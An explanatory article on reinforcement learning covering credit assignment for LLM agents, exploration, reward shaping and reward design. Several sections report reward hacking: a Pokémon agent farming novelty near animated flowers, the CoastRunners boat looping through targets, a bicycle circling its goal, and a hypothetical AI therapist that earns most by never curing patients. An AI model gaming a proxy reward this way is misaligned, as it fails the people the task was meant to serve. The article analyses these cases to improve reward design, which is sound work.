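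Treating a block of actions as one decision also shortens the chain. This avoids the bias from recorded mistakes, but the agent can't react in the middle of a block, and the number of possible blocks is enormous. On its own, this approach scored 45% across the six groups and 0% on both humanoid mazes. Combined with Xu and colleagues' check, it scored 81%, the best result in their comparison. On harder manipulation tasks lasting up to 5,000 steps, the combination scored 82%, compared with 53% for 100-step returns, though with only one run per task.

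Neither method has solved long horizons. Horizon-Scalable Q-learning reached only 28% on the giant humanoid maze. Abraham and colleagues reported 75.7%, but they used different rewards and recordings four times as long, so the two figures aren't comparable. The check also depends on the critic it is meant to improve, so if the critic ranks actions wrongly, the method will extend the wrong targets.

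### One score for a whole run

Language-model agents face the same problem. An agent that searches the web or uses software works in turns. In each turn it writes out its reasoning, calls a tool and reads the result. It usually gets a single reward at the end, for a correct answer or a finished task. According to *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, such runs last from 10 to more than 100 turns.

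GRPO gives every turn of a run the same advantage. If a failed run contains 29 sensible searches and one misread document, GRPO discourages all 30 turns equally. It also reinforces any pointless searches in a successful run. Over enough runs, useful actions would stand out because they appear more often in successes, but each run takes a lot of compute.

In *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) identify a second fault, that the baseline doesn't change during a run. Suppose an agent has a 25% chance of success at the start and a 90% chance once it has found the key document. If it then succeeds, the final turns should get only about 0.1 credit, because success was already likely. If it fails, they should get −0.9. A baseline fixed at 25% gives them 0.75 and −0.25 instead.

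In principle, a critic should supply the changing baseline. Liu, Kai and colleagues (2026) tested how well one does this in *From Outcomes to Steps*. From a point partway through a run, they sampled several possible next actions, played each one out several times to rank them by outcome, and compared the result with an ordinary PPO critic's ranking. The critic ranked actions reasonably well near the end of a run, but its ranking was close to chance far from the end.

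### Giving credit to each turn

Several methods from 2026 replace the ordinary critic's judgement with some other measure of progress. Three of them show the main options.

*TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) assigns credit using the correct answer, which is known during training. After each tool call, a frozen copy of the starting model computes how probable the correct answer is, given everything the agent has read so far. The less probable the answer, the larger the remaining gap. Each call earns the logarithm of the ratio of the old gap to the new one. Suppose the gap starts at 4. A search leaves it unchanged, opening a document cuts it to 1, and a misleading page raises it to 2. The credits are 0, +1.39 and −0.69, which add up to 0.69, the logarithm of 4/2. The total depends only on the first and last gaps, so adding useless searches earns nothing.

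The search got no credit even though it led to the useful document. TRACE therefore gives each turn a weighted average of its own credit and that of the next two turns, which raises the search's credit to +0.27. It then adds a fifth of each turn's averaged credit to GRPO's advantage for the whole run.

Liu and colleagues kept the critic and, in their method SCALE, also trained it to predict the probability that the run will succeed. An action that raises the prediction from 0.4 to 0.7 gets a credit of 0.3, plus a share of later changes in the prediction, which shrinks for changes further in the future, as in generalised advantage estimation. SCALE gives this credit less weight when the predictions are poor. If they are no better than always guessing the average success rate, the weight is zero and training reverts to ordinary PPO.

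*GraphHCA* (Zhu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) assigns credit by running the same task several times and merging the runs into one map, in which identical situations become a single point. It uses neither a critic nor the correct answer. Suppose eight runs pass through the kitchen. Four open the drawer, and three of those succeed. The other four go to the hall, and one of those succeeds. Leaving aside a small discount for long routes, the chance of success is 50% in the kitchen, 75% at the drawer and 25% in the hall. Opening the drawer gets a credit of log(0.75/0.5) = +0.41, and going to the hall gets log(0.25/0.5) = −0.69. The run that opened the drawer and failed later still gets credit for opening it.

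| Method | Measure of progress | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRACE | Probability of the correct answer | A short, known answer | 42.6% on a web research test, against 36.4% for GRPO (30-billion-parameter model) |
| SCALE | Predicted chance of success | A critic | 97.4% on simulated household tasks, against 77.6% for GRPO (7 billion) |
| GraphHCA | Success rate of runs through the same situation | Repeated situations and predictable results of actions | Up to 24.6 points above GRPO on the same household tasks |

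Credit per turn can also mislead. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *AdaStep* that it depends on chance and on what the agent does later. A single turn may also appear in very few runs. *When Denser Credit Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a typical failure, in which an agent tried a poor action only once, happened to succeed afterward, and so got a large reward for the action. The paper's remedy is to shrink credit that rests on little evidence. In Tao and colleagues' tests, spreading credit over too many later turns lowered the score to 28.9%, below the 30.0% of plain GRPO.

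Most of these methods therefore combine per-turn credit with the score for the whole run. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this on the household tasks with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Whole-run credit alone reached 85.9% and per-step credit alone 84.6%, but an equal mix reached 93.1%. Giving per-step credit more weight when the model's response was unusually surprising raised this to 96.9%. Randomly shuffling the same weights among the steps lowered the score to 88.5%, so the gain came from weighting the right steps. Each score comes from the best checkpoint of a single trained model, and choosing the best checkpoint makes the scores somewhat optimistic.

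On a test of calling software tools, SCALE scored 51.8% against 36.3% for PPO. Per-turn credit accounts for roughly a third of that gain, since a version of SCALE without it still scored 46.3%.

Differences between the newer methods are harder to interpret than their lead over GRPO. Three of the papers report identical GRPO scores for the 7-billion-parameter model, 77.6% on the household tasks and 66.1% on a simulated web shop. One of them states that it copied the scores from an earlier publication, so the baseline may have been trained only for that publication. Its results varied by about 5 points on the household tasks, while SCALE led the strongest competing methods by 2 to 4 points.

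Most of the tests also use small models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and short tasks. The household tasks end after 50 steps and the web shop after 15, while the runs that motivate the research last 100 turns. Several methods already score above 95% on the household tasks, which makes it hard to compare them there. TRACE comes closest to real use, with runs of up to 60 tool calls and some tests on the live web. It averaged 38.1% over four research tests, against 32.5% for GRPO and 58.4% for the strongest outside agent, which was trained differently. TRACE also needs tasks with a known answer, which rules out tasks such as writing a report or organising a project. For those, a designer might instead write rewards for intermediate steps by hand.

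## Finding rewards that are rare

Credit assignment can only spread a reward that the agent has received at least once. Suppose an agent must choose correctly between two actions 20 times in a row to reach a goal, and any mistake sends it back to the start. If it chooses at random, it succeeds about once in a million tries (2²⁰). Until then, every return is zero, so Q-learning's value estimates stay at zero if they started there, and REINFORCE, which scales each update by the return, doesn't change the policy.

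How rare a reward is depends on what happens after a wrong move, as well as on distance. The robot that flips a coin before every move needs 20 moves on average to reach square 4, and would need 420 if the goal were 20 squares away. If every wrong move also sent it back to square 0, as in a combination lock, reaching that more distant goal would take about 2.1 million moves.

The standard test is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player searches a series of rooms for keys and treasure. To reach the first key, the player must climb down a ladder and a rope, take another ladder, jump over a skull and climb a third ladder. *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (Salimans and Chen, 2018) reports that random actions earn a reward about once every half a million steps.

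### Exploring and exploiting

An agent exploits when it takes the action with the highest estimated value, and explores when it takes any other action. Exploring usually earns less reward in the short run, but an agent that never explores may never find a better action. The simplest compromise is the ε-greedy (epsilon-greedy) rule, which takes a random action with a small probability ε and the action with the highest estimated value otherwise.

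This rule works badly when a reward lies beyond a long stretch that the agent already knows. Suppose the agent has learned the 100 correct moves that lead to a door, again with two actions per move. Behind the door, it must choose the action it estimates to be worse five times in a row.

| Chance of a random action | Reaches the door without a mistake | Makes the five new moves |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 3 trillion | 1 in 1,000 |
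| 10% | 0.6% | 1 in 3.2 million |
| 1% | 61% | 1 in 320 billion |

With many random actions the agent almost never reaches the door, and with few it almost never tries anything new behind it.

### Rewarding novelty

A novelty bonus is an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar states. In the simplest version, the agent counts its visits to each state and earns 1/√n on the nth visit, so the bonus is 1 on the first visit, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth. As the bonus for familiar states shrinks, the agent can earn a larger bonus by visiting less familiar ones.

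Counting visits works poorly in video games, where most screens appear only once. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) measures novelty with two neural networks instead. One has fixed random parameters and turns each screen into a list of numbers. The other learns to reproduce those lists for the screens the agent has seen. Its error is small on familiar kinds of screen and large on new ones, so the agent receives this error as its bonus. On Montezuma's Revenge, PPO averaged 8,152 points with the bonus and 2,497 without it, while an average human scores 4,753. Most runs used almost two billion frames.

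The agent estimated the value of game points and of bonuses separately. The bonus estimate included bonuses earned after a game over, because an agent that stood to lose all its future bonuses would avoid risky jumps. The points estimate stopped at a game over, because the agent could otherwise collect an early reward, die on purpose and repeat.

The bonus helped with nearby discoveries but not with long-range plans. The first level has six doors and four keys, and each key works only once. To open the last two doors, the player must leave two easier ones shut and give up the points for opening them. Burda and colleagues found that their agent rarely did this, because the bonus for saving keys was too small.

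### The Pokémon agent that stayed with the flowers

Peter Whidden trained an agent to play Pokémon Red, a 1996 Game Boy game in which the player explores a large map, catches creatures and defeats the leaders of a series of gyms. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes Whidden's account of the first reward. The program stored small copies of the screens the agent had seen. When a new screen differed enough from every stored one, the agent earned a reward and the program stored that screen too.

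At first this worked, and the agent soon left the starting room. It then settled in a part of the first town with animated water, flowers, and people walking about. Their movements kept producing new screens that matched none of the stored ones, so staying there earned a steady reward for much less effort than walking to the next town. This was reward hacking, because the agent collected the proxy reward for new screens without pursuing the intended goal of exploring the map.

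Whidden fixed this by raising the threshold for how much a screen had to differ from the stored ones to count as new. Suppose animated flowers change 5% of the picture and a new street changes 60%. With any threshold between the two, the agent is rewarded for reaching the street but not for watching the flowers. After the change, the agent began to explore the rest of the map.

The fix depends on that gap. A television showing random pictures could change more of the screen than a new street does, and then no threshold would separate them. With a high threshold, the agent also ignores small changes that matter, such as a key vanishing from the floor. Dharna and colleagues consider giving the agent a description of the scene, such as "flowers present", instead of pixels. That would remove the television trap, but they warn that the agent might then find endless novelty in the descriptions.

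Progress was slow even with a working bonus. According to GamesRadar's *AI spends 7,000 hours beating Pokemon Red's first gym*, Whidden ran 40 sessions at once, and the agent had not found the second gym after 50,000 hours of play.

A later version rewarded new places instead of new screens. In *Playing Pokémon Red via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pleines, Addis and colleagues, 2025), which Whidden co-wrote, the agent received 0.005 for each new map coordinate in an episode, alongside rewards for events, healing and stronger creatures. Animated flowers do not change the agent's coordinates, so the agent gets no reward for watching them. Without the coordinate reward, the agent barely left the first town. With it, the agent got past the first gym and reached the next area in 97% of test episodes, but it beat the second gym leader in only 27%. When the coordinate reward was ten times as large,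 the agent rarely beat even the first. The test covered about a fifth of the game.

### The noisy TV problem

The flowers are an example of the noisy TV problem. If an agent earns a reward for being unable to predict what comes next, a television showing static will keep it watching indefinitely, because static never becomes predictable. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) tested this by putting a television in a maze and giving agents an action that changed the channel. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents eventually learned to collect the maze's reward consistently.

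Randomness in a game can have the same effect. Burda and colleagues trained an agent on Montezuma's Revenge with a bonus for failing to predict what followed its actions. Their version of the game sometimes repeated the previous action at random, so near a doorway the agent could not predict whether one more step would take it through. It therefore moved back and forth between two rooms, and it averaged 400 points. The two-network bonus avoids this problem because the second network only has to describe the current screen, and each screen has one right description. But a stream of new random pictures could still produce a bonus.

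*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) rewards learning progress instead of surprise. The agent predicts the next observation, and the bonus is the expected logarithm of its previous error minus the logarithm of its current one. If learning halves the error, the bonus is log 2, or 0.69. TV static is as hard to predict after training as before, so its bonus is about zero.

They tested this on a simulated car with an extra action that replaced the agent's observation with random numbers. The table shows the share of possible situations each agent visited.

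| Source of the bonus | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement among several predictors | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Two-network error | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Prediction error on features the agent can influence | 90.9% | 12.8% |

Learning progress lost the least when noise was added, but it explored less than some other methods without noise. Its lead over the method in the second row in the noisy version is small compared with the variation across its five runs. The last method is meant to ignore events outside the agent's control. It probably failed here because the agent's own action switched the noise on.

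### Returning before exploring

A bonus can also fade before the agent has finished exploring. Suppose an agent explores half of one corridor, then follows the bonus into another. By the time it has finished there, it has used up the bonus at the entrance to the first corridor, and nothing draws it back to the unexplored half. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) calls this detachment. It calls the problem in the ε-greedy example, where random actions stop the agent from getting back to a promising place, derailment.

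Their method, Go-Explore, avoids both. It keeps an archive of the states it has reached, grouping similar-looking screens together. It repeatedly picks a state from the archive, returns to it without exploring on the way, takes random actions from there and adds any new states it finds. The quickest way to return is to restore a saved copy of the simulator. The resulting action sequences may fail if anything changes, so a second stage trains a policy that can cope with randomness.

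On Montezuma's Revenge, the trained policies averaged 43,791 points, against 11,618 for the best earlier method under the same conditions. In another task, a simulated robot arm had to put an object on a particular shelf and earned a reward only for succeeding. PPO did not find any reward in a billion frames, while Go-Explore's policies succeeded in 99% of trials. For that task, however, the researchers specified which features of the state made two situations count as different. Saving and restoring states is easy in a simulator but usually impractical with a physical robot.

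### Treating a failure as success at another goal

A hockey player who misses the net to the right has still learned how to hit a puck to that spot. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced a training method based on this idea. If a robot aims for square 4 but ends its episode on square 2, the replay buffer stores its moves twice, once as a failure to reach square 4 and once as a success at reaching square 2. The second record is valid because the robot's goal doesn't affect where its moves lead.

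The method needs a policy or value function that takes the goal as input, so that practice at one goal can help with another. It also needs off-policy learning, because the agent chose its actions while pursuing a different goal. Finally, the designer must be able to tell which goal a state satisfies.

The researchers tested relabelling on a row of bits, each 0 or 1, that the agent had to match to a random target by flipping one bit at a time. Plain DQN solved the task for rows of up to 13 bits, and adding relabelling raised that to 50. A row of 50 bits has about 10¹⁵ possible states, so a novelty bonus would not have helped much.

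Relabelling teaches little if all the failures are alike. If a robot arm never moves a box, relabelling can only teach it to leave the box where it was. To train an arm to lift a box to a point in the air, Andrychowicz and colleagues at first had to start half the episodes with the box already in the gripper. They later found that placing some of the targets on the table also worked.

### Demonstrations and graded curricula

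A demonstration shows the agent a route to the reward. Learning by imitation usually takes many good demonstrations, but Salimans and Chen used a single recording as a source of starting points. Training began near the end of the recording, where the agent was one jump away from a reward. Whenever at least 20% of attempts from a starting point matched the recorded score, the starting point moved a little earlier, until the agent was playing from the beginning. This is a curriculum, a sequence of tasks that get harder as the agent improves.

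In the 20-choice task, the agent would start one choice from the goal and find the right action in two tries on average. If one success is enough to learn each choice, the agent learns the whole sequence in about 40 tries instead of a million.

After two weeks of training on 128 graphics processors, the agent scored 74,500 on Montezuma's Revenge, slightly more than the 71,500 in the recording. When the game randomly repeated the agent's previous action a quarter of the time, its average score fell to 10,000, so it had partly memorised one route. The method also worked much worse on some other games, including Pitfall!.

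### Starting from a pretrained model

A pretrained model may already succeed some of the time, which gives reinforcement learning successes to reinforce. R1-Zero, for example, started at 15.6% on AIME. If a model has a 15.6% chance of answering a question correctly, 16 attempts will include at least one correct answer 93% of the time.

A pretrained agent can also lose its skills during fine-tuning. *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (2024) identifies this forgetting as the main obstacle to fine-tuning. For example, an agent that already knows the later rooms of a game may spend its first weeks of training in the early rooms, and those updates can overwrite its skill in the later ones. The paper's tests on Montezuma's Revenge included a version of fine-tuning that also trained the agent by imitation.

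Pretrained language models have gone much further in Pokémon than Whidden's agent or the one that Pleines and colleagues trained. According to the forum post *on getting unstuck*, Anthropic's Claude finished a Pokémon game after gradual gains in memory and spatial reasoning, and Google's Gemini had beaten Pokémon Blue the year before. Both had tools, such as saved screenshots for Claude, but Claude still got stuck often.

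### Hard exploration in 2025 and 2026

Mhammedi and Cohan (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, call efficient autonomous exploration "a major unsolved problem". Like Go-Explore, their method searches without training a policy. It takes short bursts of random actions in a group of game copies. When a copy fails, it restarts from the state of the highest-scoring copy, or from the least familiar state if scores are tied. Training then works backwards from the best runs, as in the curriculum from a demonstration.

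The search found high-scoring runs using about a tenth of the experience that novelty-bonus agents needed. Among methods without game-specific knowledge, the resulting policies set records on Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall! and Venture. The method also solved simulated robot-hand tasks from camera images, using no demonstrations and a reward only for success. It needs a simulator that can return to earlier states.

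Lintunen and Machado found Wayfarer's largest gains in games that require long-range exploration, including Montezuma's Revenge. Its skills carry it to distant places that single random moves would rarely reach. It also learns its skills from features that help predict its own actions, so a countdown timer or passing traffic is less likely to attract it.

Much simpler tasks are still useful tests. *Going Beyond State-Reaching* (2026) uses a 10 × 10 grid on which a taxi must collect a passenger and deliver them to one of eight destinations. The agent is rewarded only on delivery, which random exploration is unlikely ever to achieve. NetHack is far more complex, a dungeon game in which the player must retrieve an amulet and return to the surface. Agents win so rarely that a reward for winning alone gives them nothing to learn from, so researchers usually train them on the game's score, which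 also rewards killing monsters and collecting gold.

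## Adding intermediate rewards and revising them by trial and error

NetHack's score is an intermediate reward, meaning an extra reward for apparent progress. Adding such rewards to speed up learning is called reward shaping. In their standard textbook, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto advise against it, arguing that a reward should convey what the designer wants achieved, not how to achieve it. Designers still shape rewards because agents learn slowly when rewarded only for success.

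### How a helpful bonus creates a loop

Suppose the robot on the five squares gets a bonus of 1 each time it enters square 2, as well as the 10 for reaching square 4. The bonus gives it a reward to learn from sooner, because a robot that flips a coin before every move needs 6 moves on average to reach square 2 but 20 to reach square 4.

From square 1, walking to the goal brings rewards of 1, 0 and 10. With γ = 0.9, that is worth 1 + 0.9² × 10 = 9.1. The robot could also step back and forth between squares 1 and 2 forever and earn 1 on every other move. That is worth 1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + … = 5.3, so the robot does better by going to the goal.

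With γ = 0.99, walking to the goal has a discounted return of 10.8 and stepping back and forth has a return of 50.3, so the best policy never reaches square 4.

With a bonus of b, going to the goal is worth b + 10γ² and the loop is worth b/(1 − γ²). The two are equal when b = 10(1 − γ²), which for a bonus of 1 means γ ≈ 0.949.

| γ | Largest bonus that does not make the loop better |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.9 |
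| 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 0.99 | 0.20 |
| 0.999 | 0.02 |

Raising γ so that the agent can plan further ahead may therefore make a harmless bonus harmful, even if the reward function stays the same.

Giving the bonus only once per episode stops the loop if the state records whether the robot has received it. But a one-time bonus can still cause a detour. Suppose entering a side square next to square 2 earns a single bonus of 3. Going straight to the goal from square 2 is worth 9 at γ = 0.9. Visiting the side square first is worth 3 + 0.81 × 9 = 10.29, so the robot takes the detour even though it delays the goal by two moves.

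### Rewarding changes in potential

In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found a way to add intermediate rewards without changing which policy is best. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher for more promising states. Each move from s to s′ then earns

r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains potential when it enters a promising state and loses it when it leaves. The proof sums these extra rewards over an episode from s₀ to a final state s_T.

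1. The extra reward at step t, discounted back to the start, is γᵗ⁺¹Φ(sₜ₊₁) − γᵗΦ(sₜ).
2. Every state in the middle of the episode therefore appears twice, once with a plus sign when the agent enters it and once with a minus sign when the agent leaves it. These terms cancel.
3. Only the two ends remain, so the extra rewards add up to γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).
4. If the final state has a potential of zero, the shaped return equals the original return minus Φ(s₀). The agent cannot change where it started, so every policy loses the same amount and their ranking stays the same.

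In a task that never ends, γᵀ shrinks to zero and the same result follows as long as the potentials are bounded.

Suppose square 2 has a potential of 1 and all other squares have 0. With γ = 0.9, the added reward is 0.9 for entering square 2 and −1 for leaving it. The −1 comes one step later, so it is discounted to −0.9 at the time of entry, and the added rewards for each round trip from square 1 sum to zero. The return for going to the goal from square 1 is 8.1, as it was before the designer added any rewards. The detour to the side square is also no longer worthwhile, because its potential cancels in the same way.

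The best potential for a state is the return that the best policy gets from it. With this potential, every correct move on the five squares earns 0 and every wrong move immediately earns a negative reward.

| Square | Potential | Shaped reward for moving right | Shaped reward for moving left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.29 | 0 | −0.73 |
| 1 | 8.10 | 0 | −1.54 |
| 2 | 9.00 | 0 | −1.71 |
| 3 | 10.00 | 0 | −1.90 |

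A robot with this reward doesn't need to look ahead. A designer who already knew these values would not need learning, but a rough guess also helps. If the potential rises by 2.5 per square, every move to the right earns at least 1.75 immediately. Q-learning would then raise all four estimates for moving right in its first run, instead of taking four runs to raise the estimate at square 0. A bad guess can slow learning, but it cannot change which policy is best.

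A Q-learning agent that stores its estimates in a table, starts them all at zero and receives rewards shaped by a potential learns exactly as it would with ordinary rewards and initial estimates equal to the potentials.

The guarantee depends on two details that are easy to get wrong.

- **The discount factor.** The γ in the formula must be the one the agent uses. If the designer leaves it out and gives Φ(s′) − Φ(s), each round trip between squares 1 and 2 earns a tenth of square 2's potential at γ = 0.9. With a potential of 20, the loop is worth 10.5 and going to the goal is worth 10.1.
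- **The end of the episode.** Every final state needs a potential of zero. Suppose there is a hole beside square 3 that ends the episode with no reward, and the designer gives it a potential of 12 because it is close to the goal. Falling in then earns 0.9 × 12 = 10.8 before subtracting square 3's potential, while reaching the goal earns 10. If a time limit ends the episode, the potential must be zero wherever the agent happens to be, or the agent may earn reward for almost arriving.

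According to *Calculus on MDPs* (2022), Ng, Harada and Russell also showed that no other kind of added reward is safe in every environment. Other bonuses can be harmless in a particular environment, as the bonus for square 2 is at γ = 0.9, but the designer has to check. Later researchers extended the method to potentials that also depend on the action or the time step.

Most successful robot learning has nevertheless used simpler bonuses without this guarantee, according to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*. One likely reason is that designers often want to change the best policy, for example to make a robot move smoothly, which a potential cannot do.

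### Loops in games and simulations

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known loop, which arose in CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Players earn points for hitting targets along the course, not for advancing along it. OpenAI used the game to test agents on racing because it assumed that the score would reflect the goal of finishing the race.

Its agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing its movements to hit them just as they reappeared. The boat repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way. The agent still scored 20% more on average than human players, and more than it could have scored by completing the course normally.

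The targets were part of the original game, not added by OpenAI, but they worked like a badly shaped reward. DeepMind (2020) used the case to illustrate how a shaping reward that is not based on a potential can change the best policy. If the potential were the distance covered along the course, the boat would earn nothing by circling in the lagoon.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes how Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent in 1998 to ride a bicycle to a goal, rewarding it for getting closer. The agent learned to circle the goal at varying distances, collecting reward without ever arriving. Each full circle takes the bicycle away from the goal as much as towards it, so the agent can gain reward this way only if moving away loses less reward than moving closer gains.

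Similar loops appeared in 2018, when Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on Atari games with rewards learned from human judgements. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent climbed to the top of a ladder on the way to the key and stayed there. In Private Eye, a detective game, the agent moved left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding. It sometimes jumped towards the suspect but missed, which suggests the learned reward was also high for almost catching him.

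### Confusing reward with value

Marklund and colleagues trace the ladder case to a confusion between reward and value. The top of the ladder has a high value because an agent there can soon get the key. But a designer who rewards the agent for being there treats a step toward the goal as a goal. Being there should earn no reward, because it achieves nothing in itself.

They show how much damage this can do with a three-state example, which can be told as a story about a fruit-picking robot. Each day there is a 1% chance that the fruit on a tree ripens. The robot can then climb a ladder, for a reward of −1, and pick the fruit the next day, for a reward of 20. After that it goes back to waiting. It can also stay on the ladder, for a reward of −1 per day.

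A robot that always picks the fruit completes a cycle in 102 days on average and earns 19, or about 0.19 a day. If the designer decides that climbing the ladder is a good sign and changes its reward from −1 to 1, picking the fruit earns 21 per cycle, or about 0.21 a day, but staying on the ladder earns 1 a day. The robot then stays on the ladder forever, which earns −1 a day under the original reward, the worst possible result.

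A much smaller error has the same effect. Marklund and colleagues define the degree of confusion by treating the proxy reward as a mixture of the true reward and the state's value. In the fruit example, the ladder's value is about 18.6 higher than the value of waiting. A mixture of 93% reward and 7% value gives the ladder a proxy reward of 0.93 × (−1) + 0.07 × 18.6 = 0.37 a day, still more than the 0.20 a day from picking fruit. They prove that any fixed degree of confusion, however small, leads to the worst policy if the final reward is large enough and rare enough.

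The proof covers only this three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect the problem to arise more widely when the agent can rarely return to high-reward states but can easily return to a state with high value and low reward. Their hypothetical example is an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Treatment starts by asking a patient to resist a compulsion for perhaps a minute, then gradually lengthens the time. If each short success earns reward and a cured patient leaves, the therapist earns the most reward by repeating the short exercise indefinitely.

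The same values are ideal as a potential, even though they work badly as a reward. The robot then gains only once from climbing the ladder, earns nothing extra by staying there, and loses the gain if it climbs down.

A reward that only approximates this kind of shaping is less safe. Marklund and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Bradley Knox and others of learned rewards that approximated the best policy's advantage, the quantity in the two right-hand columns of the table for the five squares. The best policy stays the best when the reward is the exact advantage, but agents given the approximate rewards did poorly on a set of tasks, probably because errors in a learned reward do not cancel along a route as potentials do.

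### Tuning a reward until it works

Designers usually pick some rewards, train an agent, watch what it does and adjust the rewards. They rarely derive a shaped reward from a formula. In their 2021 review of work on automated driving, Knox and colleagues suspected that this trial-and-error practice was widespread in many other fields, and knew of no research on its consequences.

*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 24 experts, 92% of whom had designed their most recent reward by trial and error.

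The experiments used a game called Hungry Thirsty, in which an agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. On every step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and it can eat only when it is not thirsty. It is hungry whenever it did not eat on the previous step. The intended goal is to spend as many of the 200 steps as possible not hungry. A reward function for this game consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

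Booth and colleagues tested 5,196 such rewards, after leaving out those that obviously favoured staying at the water. They trained ten Q-learning agents with each reward and ranked the rewards by how long the agents stayed fed. They then changed one training setting and ranked the rewards again. A correlation of 1 between the two rankings would mean they were identical, and 0 would mean they were unrelated.

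| What changed | Correlation between the rankings |
|---|---|
| γ from 0.99 to 0.8 | 0.07 |
| γ from 0.99 to 0.5 | 0.04 |
| γ from 0.8 to 0.5 | 0.12 |
| Step size from 0.25 to 0.05 | 0.11 |
| PPO to A2C, another actor-critic method | 0.25 |
| Any other pair among PPO, A2C, Q-learning and a deep version of double Q-learning | −0.08 to 0.13 |

The comparisons between algorithms used only 107 rewards, because training neural networks takes longer. One of these rewards produced a total of 232,055 fed steps over training with deep double Q-learning, but only 107 fed steps with A2C.

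Ten agents per reward is a small sample, so chance probably explains some of the disagreement between rankings, but it does not explain the largest gaps. Booth and colleagues took the reward whose results changed most between γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8 and repeated the test 1,000 times. The average total was between about 5,000 and 20,000 fed steps at γ = 0.99, and between about 87,000 and 102,000 at γ = 0.8.

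Rewards can thus overfit to an algorithm, which makes comparisons between algorithms unreliable. If researchers tune the reward for their own method and then run a rival method with it, the rival may lose only because of the reward. For both PPO and A2C, the best of the 107 rewards was the intended goal itself, a reward of 1 for every fed step.

### Scoring each step by how good it looks

Booth and colleagues also watched 30 people design rewards for the game. Most were doctoral students, and all had studied reinforcement learning or used it in research. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, and the ten whose agents did best earned a $10 bonus.

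All the available algorithms could learn from the intended goal alone, but 97% of the participants added intermediate rewards. They tried about four rewards each.

Booth and colleagues checked the final rewards by computing the best policy for each one and comparing it with the best policy for the intended goal. With food and water in neighbouring corners, 83% of the rewards led to the right behaviour. With food and water in opposite corners, only 47% did, so more than half of the participants had submitted a reward that did not describe the task, even though the game had only 16 or 36 squares.

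Among the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easier layout, 15 (68%) had overfitted. That is, a reward they had rejected did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant rejected a reward that led to 138,092 fed steps with deep double Q-learning and submitted one that led to 1,031. The test is easy to fail, because a reward that works perfectly with the participant's own algorithm can still do much worse than a rejected reward with one of the three.

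Most participants (83%) ranked the four situations by how good they seemed and gave each a matching number, which caused many of the invalid rewards. One participant reasoned that being fed and not thirsty was best, being hungry and thirsty was worst, and not being thirsty was better than being fed.

| Situation | This participant's reward |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −1 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0.3 |
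| Fed, thirsty | −0.35 |
| Fed, not thirsty | 1 |

The best policy for this reward is to stay at the water and drink forever, even though the ranking sounds sensible. An agent there earns 0.3 on most steps without eating. To earn more, it has to walk to the food, which may be nine steps away, and it has a 61% chance (1 − 0.9⁹) of becoming thirsty on a walk that long. If it does, it cannot eat, and it loses 1 on every step back to the water. On a three-step walk the chance is only 27%, which helps to explain why more rewards worked when the food was close.

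This participant judged each situation separately, but the agent maximises the sum of rewards over all 200 steps. Only 30% of participants mentioned that rewards add up or that the agent might visit some situations more often than others. Participants who rewarded the agent for not being thirsty made the mistake that Marklund and colleagues describe, because they treated not being thirsty as a goal rather than as a means of eating.

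The study tested mostly students on one small game, so the exact percentages may not apply to professional teams working on larger problems. But larger problems have more reward values to choose and more opportunities for loops, and designers usually have no computed best policy to check against.

### Checking a reward against a ranking

Training an agent is a slow way to find faults in a reward. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) proposed the trajectory alignment coefficient, which requires no training. A person who knows the task ranks a set of runs from best to worst, and the designer ranks the same runs by their return under the proposed reward. The coefficient measures how well the two rankings agree, from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

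Suppose a car earns 10 for driving safely, 0 for staying parked and −50 for crashing. A gamble with a 90% chance of a safe drive and a 10% chance of a crash has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. The reward therefore ranks the gamble above staying parked, but a person would probably prefer to stay parked. The four options (driving safely, gambling, staying parked and crashing) form six pairs. The two rankings agree on five pairs and disagree on one, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. A designer who sees a score below 1 knows that something is wrong and can find the problem by looking at the pairs on which the rankings disagree.

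Adding a potential to the reward does not affect the coefficient, as long as the runs in each comparison have the same starting conditions. As the proof above shows, the potential then subtracts the same amount from both returns.

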